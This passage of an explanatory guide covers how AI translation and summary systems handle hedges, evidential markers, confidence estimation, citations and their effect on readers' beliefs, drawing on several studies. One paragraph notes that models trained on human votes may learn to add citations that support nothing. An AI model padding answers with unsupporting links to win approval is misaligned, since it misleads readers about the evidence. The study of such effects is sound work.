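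The tendency towards greater confidence, with about three rises for every two falls, is better evidence and matches what Belem and colleagues found when models paraphrased within English. But the tendency was not statistically significant in seven of the 17 languages, including Japanese and Mandarin. The paper's formula also subtracts the returned sentence's score from the original's, so a positive result should mean that confidence fell, yet the paper treats positive results as rises. The Kannada example is labelled correctly, which suggests a misprint in the formula, but anyone relying on the direction should check the data.

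Six of the seven languages with no significant lean were among the most distant from English by ancestry, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that confidence rises more often in languages less similar to English. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so a builder should run this kind of test on their own model and languages.

### Passing through a third language

Translation software sometimes translates between two languages through English, because it has more training data pairing each language with English than pairing them with each other. This can lose a distinction that both languages make. For example, Turkish and Japanese can each mark information as second-hand, so a direct translation could preserve the marking. But if the intermediate English is "The soldiers burned the house", it doesn't show that the information was second-hand, so the software can't tell that it should mark this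 in the Japanese.

A hedge in the English does not fully solve the problem. Most of the bilinguals in Filipović's study translated *rashi* as "seem", and most of those translating into Japanese translated the English phrases as *yoo*. If a Japanese statement is translated into English and back in these ways, hearsay will become something the speaker judged from what they saw. Each translation would look acceptable to a reviewer who checked it alone.

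The same thing can happen when one tool translates a document and another shortens it, since the second tool doesn't receive the original endings. A checker should therefore compare the final text with the original document, not the text from the previous step. If the tools must work in sequence, the system can attach a label such as "second-hand" to the sentence and keep it through every step.

### Weighing errors by severity

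Professional reviewers often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard list of error types. The reviewer marks each error in a translation, gives it a type, such as omission or mistranslation, and rates its severity. A common scheme gives 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The score is then

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ words)

For a 500-word witness statement, the scores might be as follows.

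| Errors in the translation | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Six clumsy but accurate phrases, each minor | 6 | 98.8 |
| "Apparently" left out once, rated minor | 1 | 99.8 |
| "Apparently" left out once, rated major | 5 | 99.0 |
| "Apparently" left out once, rated critical | 25 | 95.0 |

Unless the reviewer rates the missing "apparently" as critical, the translation that falsely implies an eyewitness scores better than the clumsy one. A reviewer who thinks of "apparently" as a filler word will rate the omission as minor. The penalty also shrinks as the document gets longer. In a 5,000-word document, the same error would leave a score of 99.5 even if rated critical.

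A builder can deal with both problems by writing rules in advance. Any change in how a speaker knows something, or in how sure they are, could count as at least a major error, and as a critical one if someone will make a decision based on that sentence. A single critical error should fail the translation regardless of its score. Adding "source of knowledge" and "certainty" as separate error types also helps, since a reviewer who can choose only "omission" or "mistranslation" may not think to look for these changes.

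### Automatic scores

Human review is slow, so developers also use quality estimation, in which software scores a translation by comparing it with the source text rather than with a correct translation. Developers typically train the software on people's quality ratings, so it will probably miss whatever those people overlooked.

Chechelnitsky and colleagues compared changes in confidence with scores from CometKiwi, a widely used tool for scoring translations, in six languages. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and the highest was 0.12 when they ignored the direction of the change. None was statistically significant. The comparison may have understated CometKiwi's ability to detect these changes, because it scored only the translation out of English and the change could have happened in the translation back. Still, nobody should treat a high score as evidence that the hedges survived.

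A tester can check a scoring tool by taking a translation that a bilingual reviewer has approved, deleting "apparently" or changing "may" to "will", and running the tool again. If the score barely changes, the tool can still be used to find garbled sentences, but not to check whether a translation preserves the original's degree of certainty.

### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating a translation back into the original language and comparing the result with the source. It appeals to people who don't read the other language, since they can do the comparison themselves. It would have exposed the IPCC's mistake, because the Chinese word literally translates as "impossible".

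Back-translation can also hide an error. Suppose an English-speaking witness says "It looked like they were checking the soil", having heard this from a neighbour. In the experiment by Filipović and colleagues, most people translated such phrases into Japanese with *yoo*, which suggests that the witness saw something. Translating *yoo* back into English gives "It looked like" again, so the translation passes the check even though it wrongly suggests that the witness saw what happened.

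False alarms are also common in back-translation, because the mistake may have been made when translating back into the original language. An overly literal translation can pass easily, since its words translate neatly back into the original even if no native speaker would write them. Using a different system to translate back helps, as it does when checking claims. Back-translation is most useful for finding passages that a bilingual reviewer should look at first.

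### Asking the same questions of both texts

Another method is to write questions about the source and have one person answer them from the source and another from the translation. For the asylum statement, the questions might include "Did the speaker see the fire?" and "Who burned the house?" If the person who read the Turkish source says "No" to the first question and the person who read the English translation says "Yes", the translation has changed something that matters. This tests what readers understand, so it can catch errors that comparing words would miss, such as the Chinese readings of "likely".

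The method finds only the errors that the questions cover. A person who knows only English may not think to ask whether the speaker saw the fire, so someone who reads the source language should write the questions. People must be allowed to answer "not stated", or they will guess. Language models that answer the questions may fill gaps with what usually happens in such stories. A tester can check for this by including a few questions that neither text can answer.

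### What bilingual reviewers miss

Having a bilingual person compare the texts seems the safest option, but a good knowledge of both languages may not be enough. Tosun (2024), in *Machine translation*, showed 36 Turkish–English bilinguals sentences beside their translations, and asked whether each translation was accurate. She had changed half of the translations so that they marked the source of information wrongly. Her score was

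score = share of correct translations accepted − share of wrong translations accepted

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and someone who guesses scores about 0. The table shows the averages for translation from Turkish into English.

| Turkish sentence | Error in the wrong translations | Learned English after age 12 | Learned English earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event the speaker witnessed | Added a phrase such as "apparently" | 0.95 | 0.46 |
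| Event the speaker did not witness | Left such a phrase out | −0.22 | 0.00 |

Those who learned English later caught nearly every needless "apparently", but did no better than guessing when a necessary one was missing. Their score of −0.22 means that they accepted more wrong translations than correct ones, although it is close enough to zero to be chance. A missing word is harder to see than an extra one because the English sentence still reads normally without it.

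Some participants may have noticed the omission and not considered it a mistake, since English doesn't require speakers to say how they know something. None was a professional translator. The errors were planted, so the study doesn't show how often machine translation makes them. But it suggests that asking reviewers "Is this translation accurate?" is too vague. The reviewer should first note how the speaker knows each important fact in the source, then look for the same information in the translation. Filipović and colleagues similarly recommend explicitly teaching translators and interpreters about markers of how a speaker knows something.

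### When a person has to check

The main international standard for translation services, ISO 17100 (2015), requires someone other than the translator to compare the finished translation with the source. Machine output that a person then corrects falls instead under ISO 18587 (2017), which requires a qualified person to compare the output with the source and correct it until it is comparable to a human translation.

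Both standards are voluntary. They bind a company that claims to follow them or has promised a client that it will, so they don't apply to a chatbot that translates a news article for a reader on the spot. Some laws go further. A 2024 US health regulation requires the providers it covers to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex or technical language.

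That is a sensible model for other fields. Requiring a reviser for a menu is unnecessary and would leave many people with no translation at all. A witness statement, a diagnosis or a dosage does need review, because one missing word can change a decision and the person it affects may be unable to spot the error. If there is no time for a review, the system should label the translation as unchecked, and the person who relies on it should confirm the important facts with the speaker.

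### When the source is ambiguous

A source can also have two meanings when the translator has to choose one in English. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she", and a system that picks one will sometimes state a gender that the source doesn't give. Google Translate began showing both a feminine and a masculine version of some short Turkish sentences in 2018. A system could do the same for *-miş* by offering both "I heard that the soldiers burned the house" and "The soldiers must have burned the house", with a note that the Turkish allows either.

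Showing every ambiguity would make a long document unreadable, so the system should add a visible note only when the two meanings would lead the reader to a different decision. The note should quote the original phrase so that someone who knows the language can check it. If English can be equally vague, the translation should stay vague. For example, "the neighbour" works for a neighbour of unknown sex and needs no note. If English forces a choice that makes no difference to the reader, the system can pick the likelier meaning. In a live conversation, the system can resolve an ambiguity by asking the speaker a question such as "Did you see this yourself?"

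## Showing readers how sure the system is and how to check it

In the sentence "The supplement may improve sleep", "may" means that the researchers who reported the trial were unsure whether the supplement works. An AI system that repeats the sentence can introduce a separate uncertainty. For example, it might have retrieved a report on a product with a similar name, or a poor scan might make it unclear whether a table gives 14 minutes or 44. If the system also uses "may" to express this uncertainty, readers can't tell whether the uncertainty comes from the researchers or the system.

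Readers need to know whether the doubt is about the evidence or about the system's reading of it, because the remedies differ. Only more research can show whether the supplement works, but a reader can often check whether the system read the right report by opening it. The two doubts can also occur separately. A system can be almost certain that a report says "may", and it can be unsure whether it has correctly read a dose that the source states plainly.

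The system's doubt also affects how far a reader's belief should move. The full report justifies a rise from 0.30 to 0.46. If there is only a 0.8 chance that the system found the right report, and the wrong one would reveal nothing about this supplement, the warranted belief is

0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.30 ≈ 0.43

An answer can separate the two doubts by stating what each is about: "The authors say the supplement may improve sleep. The scan is hard to read, so the figure of 14 minutes on page 4 is worth checking."

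### Estimating the system's confidence

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers can use these probabilities to estimate confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this for multiple-choice questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. Suppose a model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.09, 0.18, 0.45 and 0.18, and the remaining 0.10 to other text. Dividing C's 0.45 by the letters' total of 0.90 gives a confidence of 0.50 in C.

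This doesn't work well for a whole sentence, because the model divides its probability among many wordings of the same fact, such as "slept 14 minutes longer" and "gained 14 minutes of sleep". For short written answers, Steyvers and colleagues therefore showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". A summariser could do the same for each claim, using a question that tests only its reading, such as "Does the report say that the supplement group slept 14 minutes longer?" The answer to "Does the supplement improve sleep?" would also depend on how uncertain the evidence is.

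Another method is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had a second model count how many of the extra answers contradicted each sentence of the original:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ extra answers)

If the system answers the same question 20 more times and 3 of those answers contradict a sentence, that sentence's confidence score is 0.85. The method doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes many times more computing, and an error will score 1 if the model misreads a table the same way every time. What the score measures also depends on which steps the developer repeats. Rerunning only the writing step shows whether the model reads the same pages consistently, while rerunning the search as well shows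 whether the answer depends on which pages the search found.

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a number, such as "80% sure". According to research that Steyvers and colleagues cite, these numbers are less accurate than confidence read from the token probabilities.

### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

Most systems express confidence only in words, or not at all. A model might use "probably" differently from people but still use it consistently. If the answers it marked "probably" were reliably right 70% of the time, a developer could measure that figure once and tell readers.

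In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as medicine, law and arithmetic. For each hedge, they measured how often the answers containing it were right in one part of a question set. They then checked whether that figure held in the rest of the set and in the other sets. Liu and Cohan ran a similar test on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but compared each hedge with how often the model's repeated answers agreed, instead of how often they were right.

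| | Liu and colleagues | Liu and Cohan |
|---|---|---|
| Compared each hedge with | Share of answers that were right | Agreement across repeated answers |
| Models and question sets | 7 and 7 | 13 and 11 |
| Average error within one question set | 8 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Average error across question sets | 18 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

The two columns use different error measures, so they can't be compared with each other, but both show that the same hedge means different things in different subjects. In the study by Liu and colleagues, answers with a given hedge were generally more accurate when the model was more accurate on the whole question set. An answer marked "probably" may therefore be less likely to be right on difficult questions, where readers most need the hedge to be reliable.

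When Liu and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average error was 17 percentage points, about as bad as when the models used words outside their original question set. The error ranged from 8 points for GPT-4o to 24 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model.

Models seem better at deciding whether to hedge than at choosing between hedges. In Liu and Cohan's test, most models ranked their hedges in a fairly similar order of confidence across question sets, but partly because unhedged sentences counted as a category. Without that category, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low error of 12 points across question sets can also be misleading, because its confidence varied little from one hedge to the next, which makes a small error easy to achieve.

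Both studies give builders good reason not to let a model choose its own phrase for how sure it is, though they tested answers to questions and don't show how models hedge in summaries. The builder can instead estimate confidence separately, measure how often claims at each confidence level are right on the system's real tasks, and have the software attach a fixed phrase to each level. The builder needs to repeat the measurements for each new subject or model. The software should use these phrases only for the system's own doubts and leave the source's hedges unchanged.

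### What readers believe about the answers

Even a well-measured estimate of how sure the system is helps only if it reaches the reader. Across their main experiments, Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants did not see the model's internal probabilities.

The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60.

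People were also too confident overall in the models' answers to the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers deliberately included many that the models answered with low confidence, and the models got only about half of them right, whereas someone used to a more accurate chatbot would expect better.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ability to do so, measured by AUC, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that may be due to chance. Adding a paragraph of reasoning to reassure readers may therefore also increase their trust in wrong answers.

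The hedges strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. In those ratings, people's confidence was better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers more clearly.

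This was a simulation, and nobody used a system that worked this way. The participants' own answers also didn't become more accurate. Participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and had no sources to consult during the task. Hedges can help readers decide when to check an answer, but readers also need sources to check it against.

### Hedging true claims

The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is evidence against the common objection that people ignore hedges, at least when the hedge opens a short answer and the reader's task is to judge that answer. People skimming a page of search results may pay less attention. Another common objection is that hedges make people doubt claims that are true.

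Hedges lower readers' trust in some true claims. If a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and hedges the 30 it is least sure about, at least 10 of the hedged answers are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, with no hedges | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| The 30 hedged answers | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| The other 70 answers | 65 | 5 | 93% |

Readers should be 50% confident in each hedged answer, because 15 are right, 15 are wrong, and readers can't tell which are which. The 15 right ones therefore get less trust than before, but the 65 right answers without a hedge deserve more trust than they would in a system that never hedges.

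The objection is sound when hedges have little to do with accuracy. If the system put the same 30 hedges on answers at random, about 24 of the hedged answers would be right, and readers would doubt them for no reason. Adding "may" to every sentence is no better, since readers can't tell which sentences are more doubtful. Vague hedges like those Bakhshi found in model-written essays are also of little use to readers. "The two pages I found give different dates for this law" is more useful than "This may not be fully accurate", because the reader then knows what to look up.

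Even a well-calibrated hedge can lead to harm. If a system is 70% sure that two medicines are dangerous together, a reader who sees "may be dangerous" might take both. The answer should state the doubt and what to do about it, such as asking a pharmacist before taking the second medicine.

### Fixed warnings and AI labels

Many products display the same notice under every answer, saying that AI can make mistakes. The notice appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help readers tell them apart. At best, it lowers their trust in all the answers by a similar amount.

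A warning specific to the subject can help readers more than a general one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy found AI Overviews on 84% of the results pages. The overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. A warning such as "Do not give this to a baby under one year old" would belong in an answer about baby care even if every other claim were correct.

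Readers also need a label saying that an AI system wrote the text, because they often can't tell from the writing. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people with training in machine learning whether abstracts in their field were written by people, by a model, or by people and then edited by a model. Participants were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), when guessing would give about 33%. They recognised only three of the 33 abstracts written entirely by a model and mistook 20 of the 33 for human work. Some relied on misleading clues, such as awkward phrasing, which they took as a sign of AI.

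The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so text from newer models is unlikely to be easier to spot. Akpinar and colleagues also told another group who or what had written each abstract. Average trust in the fully model-written abstracts was about the same in both groups, at 0.54 with the label and 0.51 without, on a scale from −2 to 2. The groups were small, and Akpinar and colleagues cite other research in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. Whether or not labels affect trust, they only show who or what wrote a text, so readers still have to check whether it is correct.

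### Declining to answer

When confidence is low enough, the system can decline to answer. In the example of 100 answers, withholding the 30 doubtful ones would raise accuracy from 80% to 93%, but readers would lose 15 right answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a mistake would do. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the system should give it when

p × benefit of a right answer > (1 − p) × harm of a wrong one

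For the release year of a film, a right answer may do about as much good as a wrong one does harm, so an answer is worth giving if p, the probability that it is correct, is above 0.5. If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should give a dose only when p is above 0.9. These thresholds apply when the only choices are to answer or say nothing. A clearly hedged answer with the source beside it is often better than either, if the reader has time to check it.

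When the system refuses to answer, it should also say why, so that readers know whether the evidence is lacking or the system failed to read it. Readers who see "The trial report would not open" can try the link, while those who see "No published trial has tested this" can stop looking. If the system could read everything except the table of side effects, it can summarise the rest and say that the table is missing.

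Google usually gives no notice when it doesn't show an AI Overview. The reader sees ordinary links and can't tell whether the software had low confidence in the answer, was set to avoid the topic or rated an overview as adding nothing. For seven queries, Xu and colleagues found the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" in a hidden element of the results page's code. Someone searching for a medicine might reasonably want to know that the software had withheld an answer, and why.

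### How often people open the links

Links let readers check an answer, but people rarely click them. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI overview on about 1% of their visits to search results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

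The 1% is probably a little too low, because the researchers collected the results pages in April, after the searches, and counted only the first three cited sources. Link placement may also matter. A desktop browser showed up to three sources beside the overview, but a phone might show none until the user pressed "Show more".

People who get an overview may have simpler questions, so these figures don't show that the overview caused the drop. Agarwal and Sen (2026) provide better evidence from a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. Over 95% of people either noticed no change or weren't sure.

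| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The overviews therefore cut clicks on outside links by 38%, even counting clicks on the overviews' own sources. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen revised the figure to 39.8% and reported that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks.

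Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Those lower down made no difference to clicks. But Google decides where each overview appears, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways, and moving an overview down might not restore the lost clicks.

Chatbots send even fewer people to their sources. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found visits to other websites in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions on US desktop computers, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question may be wider. But people also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no sources, such as drafting an email.

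Someone who doesn't click a link may have had little reason to open a page, for example if they only wanted to know when a match starts. Over half of the searches in the experiment ended without a click even when the extension had removed the overview. People whose overviews were removed also reported finding searching no harder, though the survey didn't test whether they had got the facts right. Still, the click rates are too low to assume that most readers will follow a link. If 10,000 people see an overview with a wrong dose and 1% open a cited source, about 100 have a chance of noticing the error. The other 9,900 benefit only if those readers can easily report it and someone then corrects it.

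### Citations as a reason to trust

A link may reassure people who never open it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from members of the public, who asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems and chose the better one. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. A one-unit increase on the study's scale went with odds of winning about 1.33 times as high for supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and 1.31 times as high for irrelevant ones (coefficient 0.27).

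These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But Aral and colleagues describe an experiment that supports a causal explanation. Adding links and citations to AI search results increased trust, even when those links and citations were wrong or invented.

In contrast, *SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers using a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of that site's comparisons, adjusting for the length and content of the answers. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while increasing the variety of sources by one standard deviation raised it by 1.8 points.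 They measured variety by entropy, which is 0 bits when four citations all point to the same page and 2 bits when each points to a different page.

The judges in the scientific comparisons could look at the cited sources and probably knew how to assess them. The questions also differed, so it is unclear how much of the contrast is due to expertise.

Developers train models on votes like these, so a model may learn to add links whether or not they support anything. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't clearly help. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested favoured varied sources more strongly than people did, although none of them could open a source. One standard deviation more variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points when the models judged, compared with 1.8 points when people did. A developer who uses votes for training should separately check whether each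 link supports its claim, and give no credit for a link that doesn't.

### What each design costs and catches

None of these studies tested all the ways of displaying evidence on the same readers. But the information each display shows determines which errors a reader could catch.

| Design | Cost to the reader | Errors a reader can catch | Errors a reader will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice that AI makes mistakes | A glance | None in particular | All of them |
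| Hedge that says what is uncertain | A few words | Those the system flagged | Confident mistakes |
| List of links at the end | Opening several pages and searching each | Unsupported claims, given enough patience | Evidence on pages that the system did not cite |
| Link beside each claim | Opening one page and finding the passage | Unsupported claims and missing context | Evidence on pages that the system did not cite |
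| Quoted passage beside each claim | A sentence or two, with no click | Wrong figures, dropped hedges, the wrong group of people | Anything outside the quotation |
| Refusal with links | Reading the sources | None, because there is no answer to check | Evidence on pages that the system did not link to |

Quoting the relevant passage from each source looks like the most worthwhile option, since so few people click through to the sources. The overviews audited by Xu and colleagues had about 13 claims on average. Checking them all would take six and a half minutes if it took 30 seconds to open each page and find the passage, but about a minute if it took five seconds to read each quotation. The difference matters because people use these systems to save time. Aral and colleagues report two experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task.

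A model can alter a quotation or make one up, so ordinary software should copy the passage from the saved page. The passage also has to include any nearby sentence that limits the claim, and the link should lead to that point on the page so readers can see the context. If the source is in another language, readers need a translation beside the original. Thirteen quotations would make a short answer hard to find, so the system can show them for the claims most likely to affect a decision and let readers open the rest with a tap.

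For the sleep trial, the display might look like this:

> In one trial of 120 women aged 65 to 80 with mild insomnia, those who took the supplement for eight weeks slept 14 minutes longer than those who took a placebo. They were no less tired during the day. The supplement's maker paid for the trial. The report's conclusion is that the supplement "may improve sleep". This search covered only pages in English and found no other trials.

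The quotation gives the authors' doubt in their own words, and the last line states the system's uncertainty. A reader who knows that the supplement is popular in Japan can ask for a search in Japanese.

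## Measuring what readers come to believe

A display can give the sleep trial's participants, result, funding and hedge, and some readers may still come away certain that the supplement will cure their insomnia. Comparing documents won't reveal this. A tester can find out by randomly assigning people to see the output or not, asking everyone the same questions, and comparing the answers, as in a drug trial. Without random assignment, any difference could arise because people who read AI summaries already differ from those who don't.

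### An experiment with search summaries

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 2,004 US adults. (Yiwei Xu's team is separate from the one that audited AI Overviews.) Each person looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones.

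About 400 people saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told GPT-4o to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Everyone then rated the product or practice, their intention to use it, and a related policy on six-point scales.

The table shows how far each summary moved people from the group without one, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

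| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention | 0.09 (may be chance) | −0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (may be chance) | −0.23 |

An effect of 0.25 is modest. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person who saw a benefit summary would have about a 57% chance of holding a more favourable attitude than a random person who saw none, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

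Only the harm summaries clearly changed intentions and policy views, but the difference in effect between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance on all three outcomes, so this doesn't show that warnings persuade better than praise. The policy questions covered restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, so the negative figure for harm summaries makes sense only if the researchers reversed that scale.

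The placement of a summary mattered less than its presence. Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations. Moving a benefit summary shifted them by 0.10, which may be chance, and placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. Judging from the reported differences, a benefit summary raised attitudes by about 0.30 points on the six-point scale when it was in the middle of the page and by about 0.45 when it was at the top.

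Benefit summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI in general. Yiwei Xu and colleagues asked about knowledge and trust after people had seen the page, so the summary could have influenced those answers.

### Opposite summaries of the same page

GPT-4o wrote the summaries entirely from the headlines and extracts on the page, so they contained no facts that the control group lacked. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. Yet those who saw a benefit summary ended up 0.77 points more favourable on the six-point scale than those who saw a harm summary. Both groups had the same evidence on the page, so it can't justify that gap.

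Comparing readers with people who saw no summary measures how much the summary influenced them. To learn whether that influence was warranted, a tester also needs to know what rating readers should have given. Suppose a careful expert would rate raw milk 2.0 out of 6, and people who saw no summary rated it 2.6. A harm summary that lowered readers' ratings to 2.2 would have improved their judgement, while a benefit summary that raised them to 3.0 would have made it worse.

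### Belief shift and belief switch

A tester also has to decide what counts as a change of belief. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, separated changes in strength from changes of side. They asked people how probable or how agreeable a claim was, from 0 to 100, before and after an AI answer. The slider could not rest at 50, so everyone had to lean one way. The two measures are

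belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

belief switch = 1 if the ratings fall on opposite sides of 50, and 0 otherwise

where a is 1 if the AI answer supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A positive shift is therefore a move towards the AI's position.

Suppose the AI answer says that a claim is false. A reader who drops from 95 to 55 has shifted by 40 without switching sides, while a reader who drops from 52 to 48 has switched sides with a shift of only 4. A tester who recorded only which side people took would count only the smaller change.

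In the experiment, 304 people each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. The AI answers varied in detail, from a single fact with one source to several facts, sources and statistics. Their tone also varied, from hedged (e.g. "I'm not sure") to neutral to emphatic (e.g. "undoubtedly").

| Tone of the answer | Average belief shift | Average influence people reported, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 56.7 |
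| Neutral | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 61.9 |

Neutral answers were also more likely than hedged ones to make people switch sides, but it was unclear whether emphatic answers were too. More detail increased both shifts and switches, and Wu and colleagues estimate that it added 3.7 points to the average shift. People who began with a strong belief shifted less.

The researchers changed the tone while trying to keep the facts the same, so wording probably caused most of the five-point gap between hedged and neutral answers. But every AI answer to a factual claim was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how hedges affect readers when some answers are wrong.

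No group rated the claims twice without seeing an AI answer, so the experiment can't show how much people's ratings would have changed from reconsidering alone. Some of the changes were clearly not persuasion, since in 19.3% of cases people moved away from the AI's position. This was partly because people misidentified the AI's side in about one case in ten. If we count only moves away from the side people thought the AI had taken, the share falls to 12.2%. Testers should therefore ask readers what the text said as well as what they believe.

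### Readers of the source and readers of the summary

Two experiments come closer to comparing an AI text with its source. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts about artificial sweeteners either in the original or after AI systems had passed them along about a hundred times. Readers rated the passed-on versions 0.5 to 1.0 points more credible on a seven-point scale, whether the original was hedged or assertive. The higher ratings do not seem to have produced a matching change in what people intended to do.

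In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products in stages. Everyone first read the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four of the reviews, and the other half read the four reviews before the summary. People rated the product after each stage, so the second ratings can be used to compare people who had read the summary but no reviews with people who had read the reviews but no summary.

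The summary had much more influence when it came first. According to the study's statistical model, a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale if people saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.6 if they saw it afterwards. A positive summary raised attitudes by only about 0.3 points if seen before the reviews and 0.2 if seen afterwards, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already put people near the top of the scale. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people's attitudes were closer to the reviews.

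People consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes affected their ratings more. Asking readers what influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring that influence.

Wang and colleagues produced the opposing summaries by rewriting Amazon's own, changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", for example, and chose reviews that were all favourable or all critical. The reviews were therefore not the summary's real source. The experiment also had no independent judgement of how good each product was, so it can't show whether the summary or the reviews led people closer to the truth.

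A design that could show this randomly assigns people to read the source, the summary, or neither, then compares each group's answers with the warranted belief. In the sleep example, the warranted belief is 0.46 for someone who starts at 0.30. The groups' answers might look like this.

| What people read | Average belief that the supplement works | Difference from the warranted 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
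| Nothing | 0.30 | Does not apply |
| The full report | 0.58 | 0.12 too high |
| "The supplement improves sleep" | 0.81 | 0.35 too high |

Without a benchmark, the tester would know that the summary raised belief by 0.51, but not that 0.35 of this was excess. The group that read the report also overrated the evidence, by 0.12, perhaps because they skimmed the interval or overlooked who paid for the trial. The remaining 0.23 of the excess is the extra error from reading the summary instead of the report.

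The source group can't serve as the benchmark, because readers of a source make mistakes too. Clinicians who read spun abstracts overrated the treatments. If readers of the sleep report had also ended at 0.81, a tester who compared only the two groups of readers would have found no difference and passed the summary. Conversely, a summary that puts the maker's funding in its first sentence might leave readers at 0.48, closer to the benchmark than people who read the whole report but missed the funding.

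### Setting the benchmark

Experts can set the benchmark by reading the full report and estimating its likelihood ratio. They should do this before anyone collects answers from readers, and without seeing the summary, or they may adjust their judgement to suit the result. They also need the same definition of "works" as the readers, because someone who counts any gain should give a higher probability than someone who requires a gain of at least half an hour.

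Experts will disagree, so the benchmark should be a range. If their likelihood ratios run from 1.5 to 3, the warranted belief runs from 0.39 to 0.56. If a summary leaves readers at 0.81, their belief is 0.25 to 0.42 too high, and the summary fails whichever expert is right. If readers ended at 0.50, the experiment couldn't show whether their belief was too high.

Readers rarely start from the same belief, and differences in their starting beliefs affect the average that the evidence warrants. Suppose half of them start at 0.05 and half at 0.55, for an average of 0.30. A likelihood ratio of 2 takes the first half to about 0.10 and the second to 0.71, so the warranted average is 0.40, compared with 0.46 if everyone had started at 0.30. The tester should therefore apply the ratio to each answer from the group that read nothing and then take the average. Random assignment makes that group's answers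 a fair estimate of what the other readers believed beforehand.

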